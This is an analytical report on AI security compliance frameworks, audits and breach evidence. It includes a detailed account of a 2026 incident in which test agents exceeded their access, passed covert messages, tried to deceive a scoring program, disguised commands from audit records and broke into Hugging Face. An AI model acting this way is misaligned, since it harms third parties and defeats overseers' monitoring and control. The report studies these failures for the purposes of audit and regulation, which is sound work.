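| An engineer documents the control | A two-page input validation policy, approved and dated | How many doctored CVs the filter catches |
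| An auditor checks the document | The policy exists, has an owner and had its yearly review | Whether the product still works as the policy describes |

The audit file could be entirely accurate even if a line of white text in a CV still moved that CV to the top of the list.

Checkbox compliance replaces evidence that is hard to check with evidence that is easier, and auditors have understandable reasons to accept the easier kind. A policy takes minutes to read, and two auditors will usually agree on whether somebody has signed it. Both may lack the access or skill to attack a language model. Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so the assessor may also be a colleague with a launch date to meet.

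Penalties also give companies a reason to work on whatever the auditor will look at. A company faces a penalty for a missing document at the next audit, but none for an untested weakness until someone exploits it.

A crosswalk can then make one weak document count as evidence under many frameworks. Suppose the provider's crosswalk links the policy to SI-10, to Measure 2.7 in the NIST AI framework, to a control in ISO/IEC 42001 and to Article 15(5). All four rows turn green on the basis of the same two untested pages, so they are not independent confirmations. An auditor for one framework may also trust the policy more because an auditor for another has already accepted it.

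Good evidence can be reused in the same way. For example, a dated test report on doctored CVs could support several of those rows and save a lot of repeated work. The crosswalk only applies existing evidence to more rows, so a company that wants to know how well protected it is should count the separate pieces of evidence as well as the green rows.

### What perfect compliance leaves open

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, looked for the security problems that would remain if an organisation followed a standard exactly and did nothing more. They read three US standards line by line: IRS Publication 1075, which protects federal tax information; PCI DSS, which covers payment cards; and CIP 007-6, one of the standards for the electric grid. They found 148 such problems.

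At least three researchers examined each standard and logged problems independently. They discarded any problem they couldn't all agree on. For the tax standard, which all six researchers read, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.815, so they were fairly consistent in what they noticed.

Four outside experts then assessed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, judged 10 plausible in other organisations and rejected three. Two worked for New York City Cyber Command, which oversees security for the city's departments. The others were a member of the PCI standards council and a co-author of the grid standard.

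The evidence behind these confirmations varies. The New York officials had administrator access to a network that holds tax data, so they could look for each problem directly. They confirmed 17 of their 20 problems. The card and grid experts had no such access and relied more on experience. They confirmed 19 of their 29 and called nine plausible.

The researchers also chose the 49 problems partly for their seriousness, so the 73% confirmation rate may not hold for the other 99. They rated problems with the tax standard as more likely to occur than the New York officials did, but the two groups rated severity similarly.

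Some problems were omissions. The tax standard did not require technicians to check a backup before restoring it, so they could reinstall a version that an attacker had already compromised. Others were vague terms. The same standard required a review of access policies after any "significant change" but did not define the term, so a reviewer could avoid the work by calling every change insignificant.

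Precise rules also caused problems. The tax standard required organisations to expire passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. Stevens and colleagues point out that this forced some organisations into a worse decision than they would have made without the rule. Another rule required staff to check the destruction of every third piece of electronic media, whether a small memory card or a large disk.

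Checkbox compliance is difficult to fix by rewriting standards, because a vague rule leaves room for a token effort, while a precise one can go out of date and then require the wrong thing. The problem is worse for AI, because attack methods change within months and a standard may take years to revise. A rule that sets a testable result, such as a maximum success rate for a stated kind of attacker, would go out of date more slowly than one that requires a particular filter.

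An audit can also miss weaknesses outside its scope. PCI DSS applied its safeguards to the part of a network that holds card data, so a company could pass with no security elsewhere, even though an intruder might enter through the unprotected part and move from there to the card data. An AI provider could similarly limit an audit to the model and leave out the mail server and databases that the model can reach.

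The New York officials dismissed two of the problems because the city already did more than the standard required. It encrypted entire tax records and combined several sources of information in background checks. An organisation that only met the standard would still have both problems.

All four experts had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST has insisted that compliance programmes were never meant to be used that way. Auditors used the same approach in New York's audit in early 2018, which took the compliance team and several technicians about four months to prepare for. Four experts are too few to show how common the practice is, but they came from three sectors.

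None of the three standards concerns AI, but Publication 1075 takes most of its technical controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue that many AI crosswalks map to. Mapping an attack to an SP 800-53 control therefore links it to the kind of text that auditors in New York checked off line by line.

### What organisations add to the mandates

Most security staff say they fill any such gaps in standards. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, surveyed 40 security professionals in US essential services, such as healthcare and finance. Thirty-seven said their organisations had gone beyond what they understood the rules to require, and only 10 believed that compliance alone was enough for baseline security.

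Common additions included multi-factor authentication, regular reviews of who has access to accounts, and threat hunting, in which staff search for intruders who have escaped detection. Organisations often adopted them after an incident, on an outside expert's advice, to cut costs, or at the request of an executive, who sometimes had no technical knowledge.

Respondents said the additions sometimes brought unproven products, badly managed processes and more information than staff could handle. They tended to be happier with measures that needed little human involvement. AI controls that depend on people, such as a recruiter's review of a shortlist or an analyst's response to an alert, may therefore run into similar problems.

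The figure of 37 out of 40 is probably too high for organisations in general. The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts, mailing lists, social media and referrals, and people who volunteer for surveys like this may work for unusually careful employers. The respondents' low opinion of compliance is also hard to interpret, because they may have been thinking of a poor standard or of an employer that followed a good one badly.

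Stevens and colleagues could not always tell what counted as an addition and had to trust their respondents. For example, one outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework calls for authentication "commensurate with the risk", so whether multi-factor authentication is required or extra depends on someone's judgement of the risk. The words "where appropriate" in Article 15 of the AI Act will create the same difficulty.

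Coverage scores leave out most of the security work that staff do beyond the standard. A company that hunts for intruders gets the same score as one that doesn't, unless the framework includes threat hunting. If managers set budgets by the score, they could first cut the measures that staff added to fill gaps in the standard.

### Certified apps with ordinary flaws

Certification should reduce checkbox compliance, because an outside specialist examines the product itself. Mandal, Ami and colleagues tested this in *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, using phone apps that control Internet-of-Things devices, such as household cameras. By January 2023, ioXt, an industry alliance with its own security standard, had certified 11 such Android apps. The researchers checked all 11 for ten well-known mistakes in the use of cryptography.

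Mandal and colleagues found 35 such vulnerabilities in nine of the 11 certified apps, and 22 in eight of 11 comparable uncertified apps. They conclude that the two groups were similarly vulnerable for most types of mistake. The samples are too small to show that certification makes apps worse, and certified apps may be better in respects the researchers did not test. But buyers could not have relied on the certificate to rule out these mistakes.

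Mandal and colleagues compared the flawed apps with ioXt's standard and four other standards or guidelines, and could not establish that the apps violated the letter of any of them. Some requirements were broad enough for a developer to defend weak code, some gave testers wide discretion, and ioXt's standard made essential protections optional with phrases such as "where possible".

One app seems to have gone further than exploiting loose wording. Its code built the name of a weak encryption mode by altering letters in the name of a stronger one, so searching the code for the weak mode's name would not have found it. Three automated tools missed it, and Mandal and colleagues found it by reading the code. They regard it as an attempt to evade checks, although the code alone does not prove the programmer's motive.

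The way companies buy certification may explain part of the result. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and regulators license laboratories for following proper procedures, not for finding vulnerabilities. A thorough laboratory may therefore lose business to a quick one. Companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certificates also pay their auditors, so those auditors could face the same pressure.

People outside this arrangement seldom know about its weaknesses. In a survey of 173 users of these devices, an overwhelming majority trusted certified apps to be secure, and descriptions of compliance failures did not weaken that trust. A badge or public score card for an AI product could create similar trust, regardless of the evidence behind it.

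### Scoring the security of AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) applied the 2020 method to AI. Five researchers read three documents line by line: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's data regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI prepared for the European Commission. They found 136 concerns, and four industry experts reviewed a selection of them. Alpha was between 0.84 and 0.90.

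The main result from Madhavan and colleagues is a "compliance-security gap", which they describe as the share of high-risk concerns that a framework leaves unaddressed. The percentages they report for this gap do not match the paper's own counts.

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23%, and 56.41% in the discussion |
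| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80.00% |

In the published figures, the ICO toolkit looks clearly worst, but in the corrected figures the three barely differ. One table in the paper also swaps the rows for NIST and ALTAI, so the counts here follow the detailed sections.

The percentage would be misleading even with correct arithmetic. It is the number of serious concerns divided by the number of all concerns the researchers found, so it does not measure how many risks a framework handles. If NIST fixed all 29 less serious concerns and nothing else, its gap would rise from 63% to 100%.

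The "attack vector potential index" is another measure, supposed to show how exposed a framework leaves its users. ALTAI scores 0.51, NIST 0.29 and the ICO toolkit 0.30. To calculate it, the researchers sort the concerns by root cause, multiply each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk, and add the results. The index therefore measures how concentrated the causes are. It would be 1 if every concern had the same cause, and 0.25 if there were four equal causes.

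ALTAI gets its high score because 19 of its 28 concerns come from one cause, poorly defined processes. All three published scores match, to two decimal places, the sum of the squares of each cause's share of the concerns, so the index contains almost no information about attacks.

The paper also treats average "root cause" scores of 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the other two frameworks as evidence of what makes the frameworks weak. But each framework's scores are shares that add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes, which is three for ALTAI and four for the others. The discussion section gives a root cause score of 8.50 and an attack index of 4.23, although neither can exceed 1 under the paper's formulas.

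The counts of root causes are more useful. Missing instructions and vague wording account for 93 of the 136 concerns (68%), compared with 41 of the 81 problems in the tax standard (about half). Different teams classified the causes, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the looser form of the AI frameworks. For example, the NIST document refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them.

Madhavan and colleagues recognise that these documents were not written as security standards, but they object that organisations use them that way. Leaving a limit undefined makes sense in a voluntary framework for many industries, but it becomes a weakness once an auditor treats the wording as a requirement, because almost any limit will satisfy it. The real incidents the paper uses as illustrations add little to its case, because several, including a 2015 data breach at a health insurer and the fatal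 crash of an Uber self-driving car, happened before NIST published its framework.

### Checkers and interviews on the AI Act

Many companies will first encounter the AI Act through an online questionnaire. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 such tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They ran six invented cases, including a provider of CV-screening software, through eight of the tools and collected 48 reports. One tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

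The tools are much better at classifying a system than at covering the duties that follow. Ten of the 12 cover the rules on prohibited and high-risk systems, but only four cover Article 15. This is understandable, since a few questions can establish that a product screens job applicants, whereas judging its security takes test results and design documents. Only four of the eight questionnaire tools state in their reports whether the user is a provider or a deployer, although most duties depend on that role.

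Two tools give a compliance score, which may rest only on the user's own answers or on a comparison with uploaded documents. A company can raise a score based on its own answers without changing its product. Another tool, COMPL-AI, offers better evidence because it bases its result for cyberattack resilience on benchmark tests of the model. A chatbot in the study classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

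Tao and colleagues warn that these tools may create a false sense of compliance. Their prediction is reasonable, but they studied the tools, not the people who use them. Some tools are offered only as a way to classify a system. These may help as a first orientation, but someone could file the result as if it were an assessment.

*Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) draws on interviews in large organisations that show some of the confusion crosswalks are meant to relieve. One participant said that the high-risk rules bring "a lot of documentation and technical set up". Another lacked the information to say how the organisation guaranteed compliance. A third reviewed AI risks but was not aware that anyone had considered the Act. A crosswalk could help these people find the right articles, but it wouldn't show them who in the organisation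 was responsible.

Other recent interview studies focus on particular parts of the work. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) combines a survey with eleven expert interviews to assess guidelines for software teams. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports interviews with ten experts, most of them based in Germany, about the effort of compliance mapping and about recent audit findings. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) covers data quality under the AI Act and EU data-protection law, and includes interviews with four legal and compliance staff in the audit sector.

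Interviews on this scale can show how people go about compliance, but not how often a problem occurs. People may also be reluctant to admit that their own compliance exists only on paper. An interviewee's opinion that a control is useful is much weaker evidence than a test in which the control stops an attack.

### What mandates do well

Defenders of compliance mainly argue that mandates win money for security and set a minimum, and that shared standards spare companies from proving the same thing repeatedly.

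The claim about money has good support, at least for staff time. One organisation in the 2020 study had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance. New York City Cyber Command had five employees and three consultants working only on compliance, and each of the 143 departments it oversees had its own compliance team. Fines help explain this staffing. An energy company had recently paid $10 million for breaking the rules, and card companies can charge merchants between $5,000 and $100,000 a month until they comply.

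It is less clear how much of this effort improves security. The four months of preparation in New York may have included both real repairs and paperwork, and Stevens and colleagues do not separate the two. Mandates are also not the only way to get a budget, since respondents in the 2022 survey often credited an incident or an executive's request.

The evidence is mixed on whether compliance provides a security baseline. The 81 problems affect at most 81 of the tax standard's 309 controls, so researchers looking for faults raised no objection to at least 228. Most of the problems were of moderate or low risk. An organisation with no security programme would almost certainly be safer if it followed that standard. However, only a quarter of the survey's respondents thought compliance gave them a baseline, and the certified apps did no better than the uncertified ones.

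Even a modest requirement could help with AI security because the starting point is low. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them. A rule requiring such a process would be new to most of the others. Some would satisfy it by just filling in a form, but some would probably find a problem they would otherwise have missed.

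Gekker and colleagues also argue that without agreed standards, each organisation has to assess AI security for itself, which wastes effort and leaves gaps. They don't estimate how much effort agreed standards would save, but it could be a lot, since the 40 respondents in the 2022 survey worked with more than 21 standards between them. The saving comes from using the same evidence several times, which is also how a weak policy ends up supporting four frameworks. The companies that reuse evidence most therefore have the most reason to test it.

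In *AI Security Priorities*, experts rated standards as worthwhile but not the top priority. Fourteen workshop participants from industry, government and civil society scored the importance of possible projects, and seven other experts scored the effort required. The researchers then calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by effort and by the number of existing projects plus one. Standards came seventh on the published list for cost-effectiveness but did not reach the top ten for importance. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies came seventh for importance.

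Auditing protocols look better in the appendix, where they have the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, 1.74, against 0.54 for standards. The published cost-effectiveness list omits them because the report presents them under importance. On these scores, the experts saw more value in better ways of checking security than in writing more requirements.

The rankings are fragile, however. The researchers converted importance ratings to points, counting a 4 as 10 points and a 5 as 100. If one of the 14 participants had raised a rating from 4 to 5, the average would have risen by more than six points, about a fifth of the score for standards. Some of the report's authors also work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from demand for audits. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the report with the conflict in mind.

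Gekker and colleagues' advice on audits still follows from the field studies. They warn that compliance may become a "box-checking exercise" unless assessments test real security outcomes. They want auditors to examine how a control works in practice as well as its documentation, and they suggest rotating assessors and separating audits from paid advice. They also propose studying whether assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations that score well have fewer security incidents.

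## Breach, insurance and incident records

An audit can establish that a company's controls work without showing that the company suffers fewer breaches. The direct test of whether crosswalks reduce breaches would compare companies that use one with similar companies that don't. None of the crosswalks described so far comes with such a comparison, and for some it would be too early. OWASP released its crosswalk only in September 2026, so even a company that adopted it immediately has used it for just three months.

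Older compliance schemes have a longer record, but it applies only indirectly to crosswalks, because certification requires an organisation to put particular controls in place, whereas a crosswalk only points to them.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations in five areas of technical control against common internet attacks. The basic certificate is based on a verified self-assessment. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

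Supporters of Cyber Essentials most often quote figures on insurance. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology ministry commissioned from a research firm, cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. When the evaluation came out in October 2024, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark gave a figure of 92% in a speech published by the government, and said "we can now prove that" the scheme works.

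If uncertified organisations made 100 claims, the same number of certified ones would make 20 by the first figure and eight by the second. Neither figure shows that certification caused the difference, because careful organisations may be more likely to certify. Suppose that certification has no effect, and that each year 1% of careful organisations and 10% of careless ones make a claim. If only careful organisations certify, and the uncertified group is half careful and half careless, the claim rate is 1% for the certified group and 5.5% for the uncertified group, so the certified group's rate is 82% lower.

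Real organisations probably don't divide so neatly, but the certified group is unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts it at just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, or under 1%. Certified organisations also told DSIT's researchers that they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. DSIT accepts that they may have cared more about security to begin with, but it also suspects they were overconfident, since some interviewees said certification had revealed gaps they hadn't known about.

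How organisations get cyber insurance may also bias claims data. Some receive it with certification at no extra cost and may forget to claim, while those that bought the same policy separately may have expected to need it. Claims data also omit attacks that nobody noticed.

DSIT's survey also had a comparison group of 516 organisations that had never certified, alongside 606 current or former certificate holders, but it mostly measured opinions. Among the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and the uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own grasp of security. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% found the effect too hard to judge.

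DSIT also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, compared with none without the controls. Self-selection can't explain this result, because the study tested controls against vulnerabilities rather than comparing organisations. The study supports the choice of controls, but doesn't show how well certified organisations apply them. It also has little bearing on prompt injection, since neither a firewall nor a software update would stop a model from following a hidden instruction in an email.

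Of the 53 surveyed organisations that held an ISO 27001 certificate for information security but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. Someone building a crosswalk could easily link ISO 27001 to all five Cyber Essentials control areas and report 100% coverage, yet about 22 of these organisations would still have had a gap. The sample is small, and the answers are self-reported, so the true share with gaps would be higher if the organisations were overconfident.

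### Hospitals and individual controls

US hospitals provide better data on breaches because federal rules require them to report any breach of health records that affects 500 or more people. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied a federal programme in which hospitals attested that they met standards for electronic records, including security requirements. They compared how breaches changed at these hospitals and at matched hospitals that had not attested.

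The hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Their accidental internal breaches rose at first and fell later, and attestation had no detectable effect on malicious insiders. Comparing changes removes any fixed difference between careful and careless hospitals, but hospitals may also look harder for breaches once they attest, which may be why accidental breaches seemed to rise.

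A control can also work less well than expected. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found that encryption software was not associated with a fall in publicised data losses. Losses through internal fraud and missing equipment increased. Encryption does little against an employee with a valid password, and staff may take less care of a laptop that they believe is safe.

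Insurance records can be used to compare security controls. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) reported that organisations with automated tools for enforcing secure settings were about six times less likely to have an incident than those without. The factor was only 1.4 for organisations that used multi-factor authentication for all remote access, administrator accounts and critical data. A coverage score would count each of these controls as one link despite this difference. The factors are uncertain, because clients have a reason to overstate their security to an insurer, and a company with automated settings probably has other good security practices too.

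*SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of this literature, shows that simple comparisons can make security look harmful. Large companies tend to spend more on security and attract more attacks, so spending and breaches can rise together. When researchers account for each organisation's exposure and how much attackers target it, better security is associated with fewer compromises. The relationship is clearer in studies that use several measures of security.

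The outcome evidence is therefore reasonably good for controls that organisations actually apply, and much weaker for certificates. A crosswalk's effect on outcomes is less direct still, because it depends on whether the company chooses a useful control from it and makes that control work.

### What AI incident records contain

The studies above contain no comparable claims data for AI attacks, so most of the evidence comes from descriptions of single incidents. An ATLAS case study breaks an attack or a research exercise into steps and labels each with a technique. The AI Incident Database also includes harms that involved no attack.

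Guilherme Junior, who develops OWASP's crosswalk, also maintains the dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (emmanuelgjr). It tags incidents with codes from both OWASP lists, the NIST AI framework and ATLAS. He also provides a script that reports the incidents for any one entry, such as LLM01. A security team can use the report to show a sceptical manager that the kind of problem described in a crosswalk row has actually occurred. The dataset's LLM codes follow the 2025 numbering, not the 2026 edition's.

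Breach, insurance and incident records can't show whether a control works, because they cover companies that had an incident but not those that stopped the same attack. They also can't show how likely an incident is. Even if 40 of 100 recorded incidents involved prompt injection, a company couldn't work out its own chance of such an incident, because nobody has counted the systems that attackers could have targeted.

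Published incidents are also a skewed sample, since they come disproportionately from developers that look for problems and disclose them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that, among developers of the most advanced models, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, in which a model escapes its test environment. No law required such disclosure. The other developers may have had no failures, not noticed them or not disclosed them.

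A company that discloses incidents may publish only some of them. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. A database built from public reports would therefore contain at most about a third of them. The figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident.

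Other incidents become public because outsiders happen to find them. In one case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and left roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits the discovery to outside researchers. Incident databases omit any incident that neither the developer nor an outsider notices.

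### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to attack it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when the company was training research models it did not intend to release. In most settings, the agents were supposed to work separately, and many had no internet access. They found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and later used the same service to reach the internet.

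On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had created another.

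The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been unsolvable. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face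 put more weight on a search for answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents reached five customer datasets before Hugging Face stopped them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

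Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says that an internal alert on 19 July led it to the agents' activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI has claimed it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. If OpenAI's published account is right, its monitoring eventually worked, though more than three weeks after the first alert.

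METR's investigation is much stronger evidence than an ordinary incident report. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

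METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This matters for compliance evidence because an auditor who checks AU-6, the SP 800-53 control on reviewing audit records, would normally assume that the records show what happened.

### Catalogue entries for an incident with no outside attacker

The right catalogue entries depend on whose crosswalk it is. Hugging Face suffered an ordinary intrusion, in which the intruder used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into its servers. ATT&CK and SP 800-53 cover such intrusions well, and most of the same controls would help whether the intruder was a person or a program.

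The catalogues fit OpenAI's case less well because the attackers were its own agents. The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks on AI systems and people's misuse of them, but nobody attacked these agents or asked them to harm Hugging Face. Many ATLAS techniques would match the agents' individual steps if the mapper treated the agents as the adversary. That mapping would describe the break-in accurately, but much of the advice attached to those techniques is about protecting a model from outsiders rather than restricting what the model can reach.

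OWASP's agentic list fits best because it covers weaknesses, which can exist without an attacker. Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* names the list's ten entries, and at least four apply: identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08) and rogue agents (ASI10). Whether agent goal hijack (ASI01) applies is debatable. Agents adopted goals from one another, and after one hesitated over an unauthorised action, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, but no outsider had planted the goal.

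OWASP had published this list seven months before the break-in. A company in OpenAI's position could have linked ASI07 to a control that separates agents and marked the entry as covered, since its agents were supposed to be separate. But the gap was in an ordinary service for downloading software, which METR understands was not designed to separate its users' activity. A crosswalk row lists a weakness and a control, but someone still has to find every component where the control must work.

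SI-4, the control on system monitoring, would also have passed on 27 June if the test had checked only whether the monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. The failure came afterwards, when staff judged the alert less serious than it was. A useful crosswalk would link rogue agents to incident response as well as to monitoring, and include a request for evidence that staff had practised stopping an evaluation.

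OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the agents pursued aims their developers did not intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Security control catalogues offer little on alignment. The causes OpenAI listed include impossible tasks with no safe way to give up and training that rewarded cheating. Someone who started mapping from SP 800-53 would be unlikely to think of either.

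### The legal duties

The obligations that crosswalks usually list fit the incident poorly too.

| Law | Relevant duty | Did it apply to OpenAI in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | No, according to the state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Doubtful, because OpenAI never released the main model |
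| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 73 | Secure high-risk systems and report serious incidents | No: hacking tests are not a high-risk use, and the rules had not started |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Report exploited vulnerabilities in one's products | No: the duty began in September |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Yes, the state alleges |
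| California's public nuisance law | Avoid interfering with rights that the public shares | Yes, the state alleges |

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has been in force since January 2026. According to KQED, its reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the hack below the reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

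Under the AI Act, the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market, and Article 2 exempts research and testing before that point. The main model was unreleased, so it seems to fall outside Article 55. The answer is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which KQED describes as a separate OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reproduced part of the attack and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time anyway, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August, as The Next Web reported.

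OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the German wiki. The company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm. The Next Web points out that an incident with no theft and no demonstrated harm has no obvious deadline. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take, but he would not say when OpenAI had filed this one.

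The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty depends on a "malicious actor" having exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. If an AI agent exploits a flaw in future and no person intended it to, lawyers could dispute whether a malicious actor exists. A cautious manufacturer would report the flaw anyway, because criminals could use it too.

With no specific duty that clearly applied, California sued under its general laws on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored warning signs and broke its own internal policies, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*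 (Boone, 2026) said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

A crosswalk from rogue agents to SB 53 and the AI Act would have given OpenAI's lawyers almost nothing to act on, but the company still ended up in court. The state's case rests partly on OpenAI's public statements about its security. A company that advertises a high coverage score and then suffers a breach could face a similar argument, particularly if it never tested the controls behind the score.

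### A study that could settle the question

One well-documented case can show how a mapping might fail, but not how often mapping helps. A randomised trial could measure that. The participants would be companies that run language-model agents with access to customer data, and an insurer could recruit them by offering them all the same discount.

Researchers would randomly assign each company to one of three groups. One group would get a crosswalk with codes only. Another would get a crosswalk with relationship types and the evidence that would satisfy each link. The comparison group would get a list of the same attacks and safeguards, with no links to frameworks or laws. All three would receive the same money and hours of expert help, since extra attention alone might improve security.

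Breaches are too rare to be the main outcome in a small trial, though they would be the most natural one to measure. Suppose 5% of companies suffer a serious AI incident each year and a crosswalk halves that rate. Researchers would need about 900 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

An attack test needs far fewer companies. Outside testers would attack each company's product at the start of the trial and again a year later, without knowing which group the company was in. They would make the same number of attempts each time and adapt to the defences. The main outcome would be the share of scenarios in which they succeeded at least once. If that share averaged 40% in the comparison group and varied between companies with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 44 companies per group would be enough to detect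 a fall to 25%. A trial with 150 companies would leave some room for dropouts.

An auditor, also not told which group each company was in, would rate each company's compliance, and the companies would record the hours they spent on it. If a crosswalk group got better compliance ratings or saved time but its systems were as easy to attack as the comparison group's, the crosswalk would only have made compliance easier to show. If its systems were harder to attack, the crosswalk would have made them safer. If only the group with the fuller crosswalk improved, the extra columns would have been worth the work of filling them in.

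Any participant could download a public crosswalk, so researchers should analyse companies by the group they were assigned to, whatever they used. This would probably make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The insurer could then follow claims for several years to see whether companies that did better in the attack tests also had fewer losses.

If a trial proved impractical, contract rules would be a reasonable substitute. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certificate holders said they first certified mainly because government contracts required it, so their decision is less likely to reflect how careful they are. If a government began to require a completed crosswalk from some AI suppliers but not others, researchers could compare how attack results and claims changed in the two groups, much as Kwon and Johnson did with hospitals. In either study, testers should be allowed to attack the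 whole system, including routine parts such as the service that downloads software packages.
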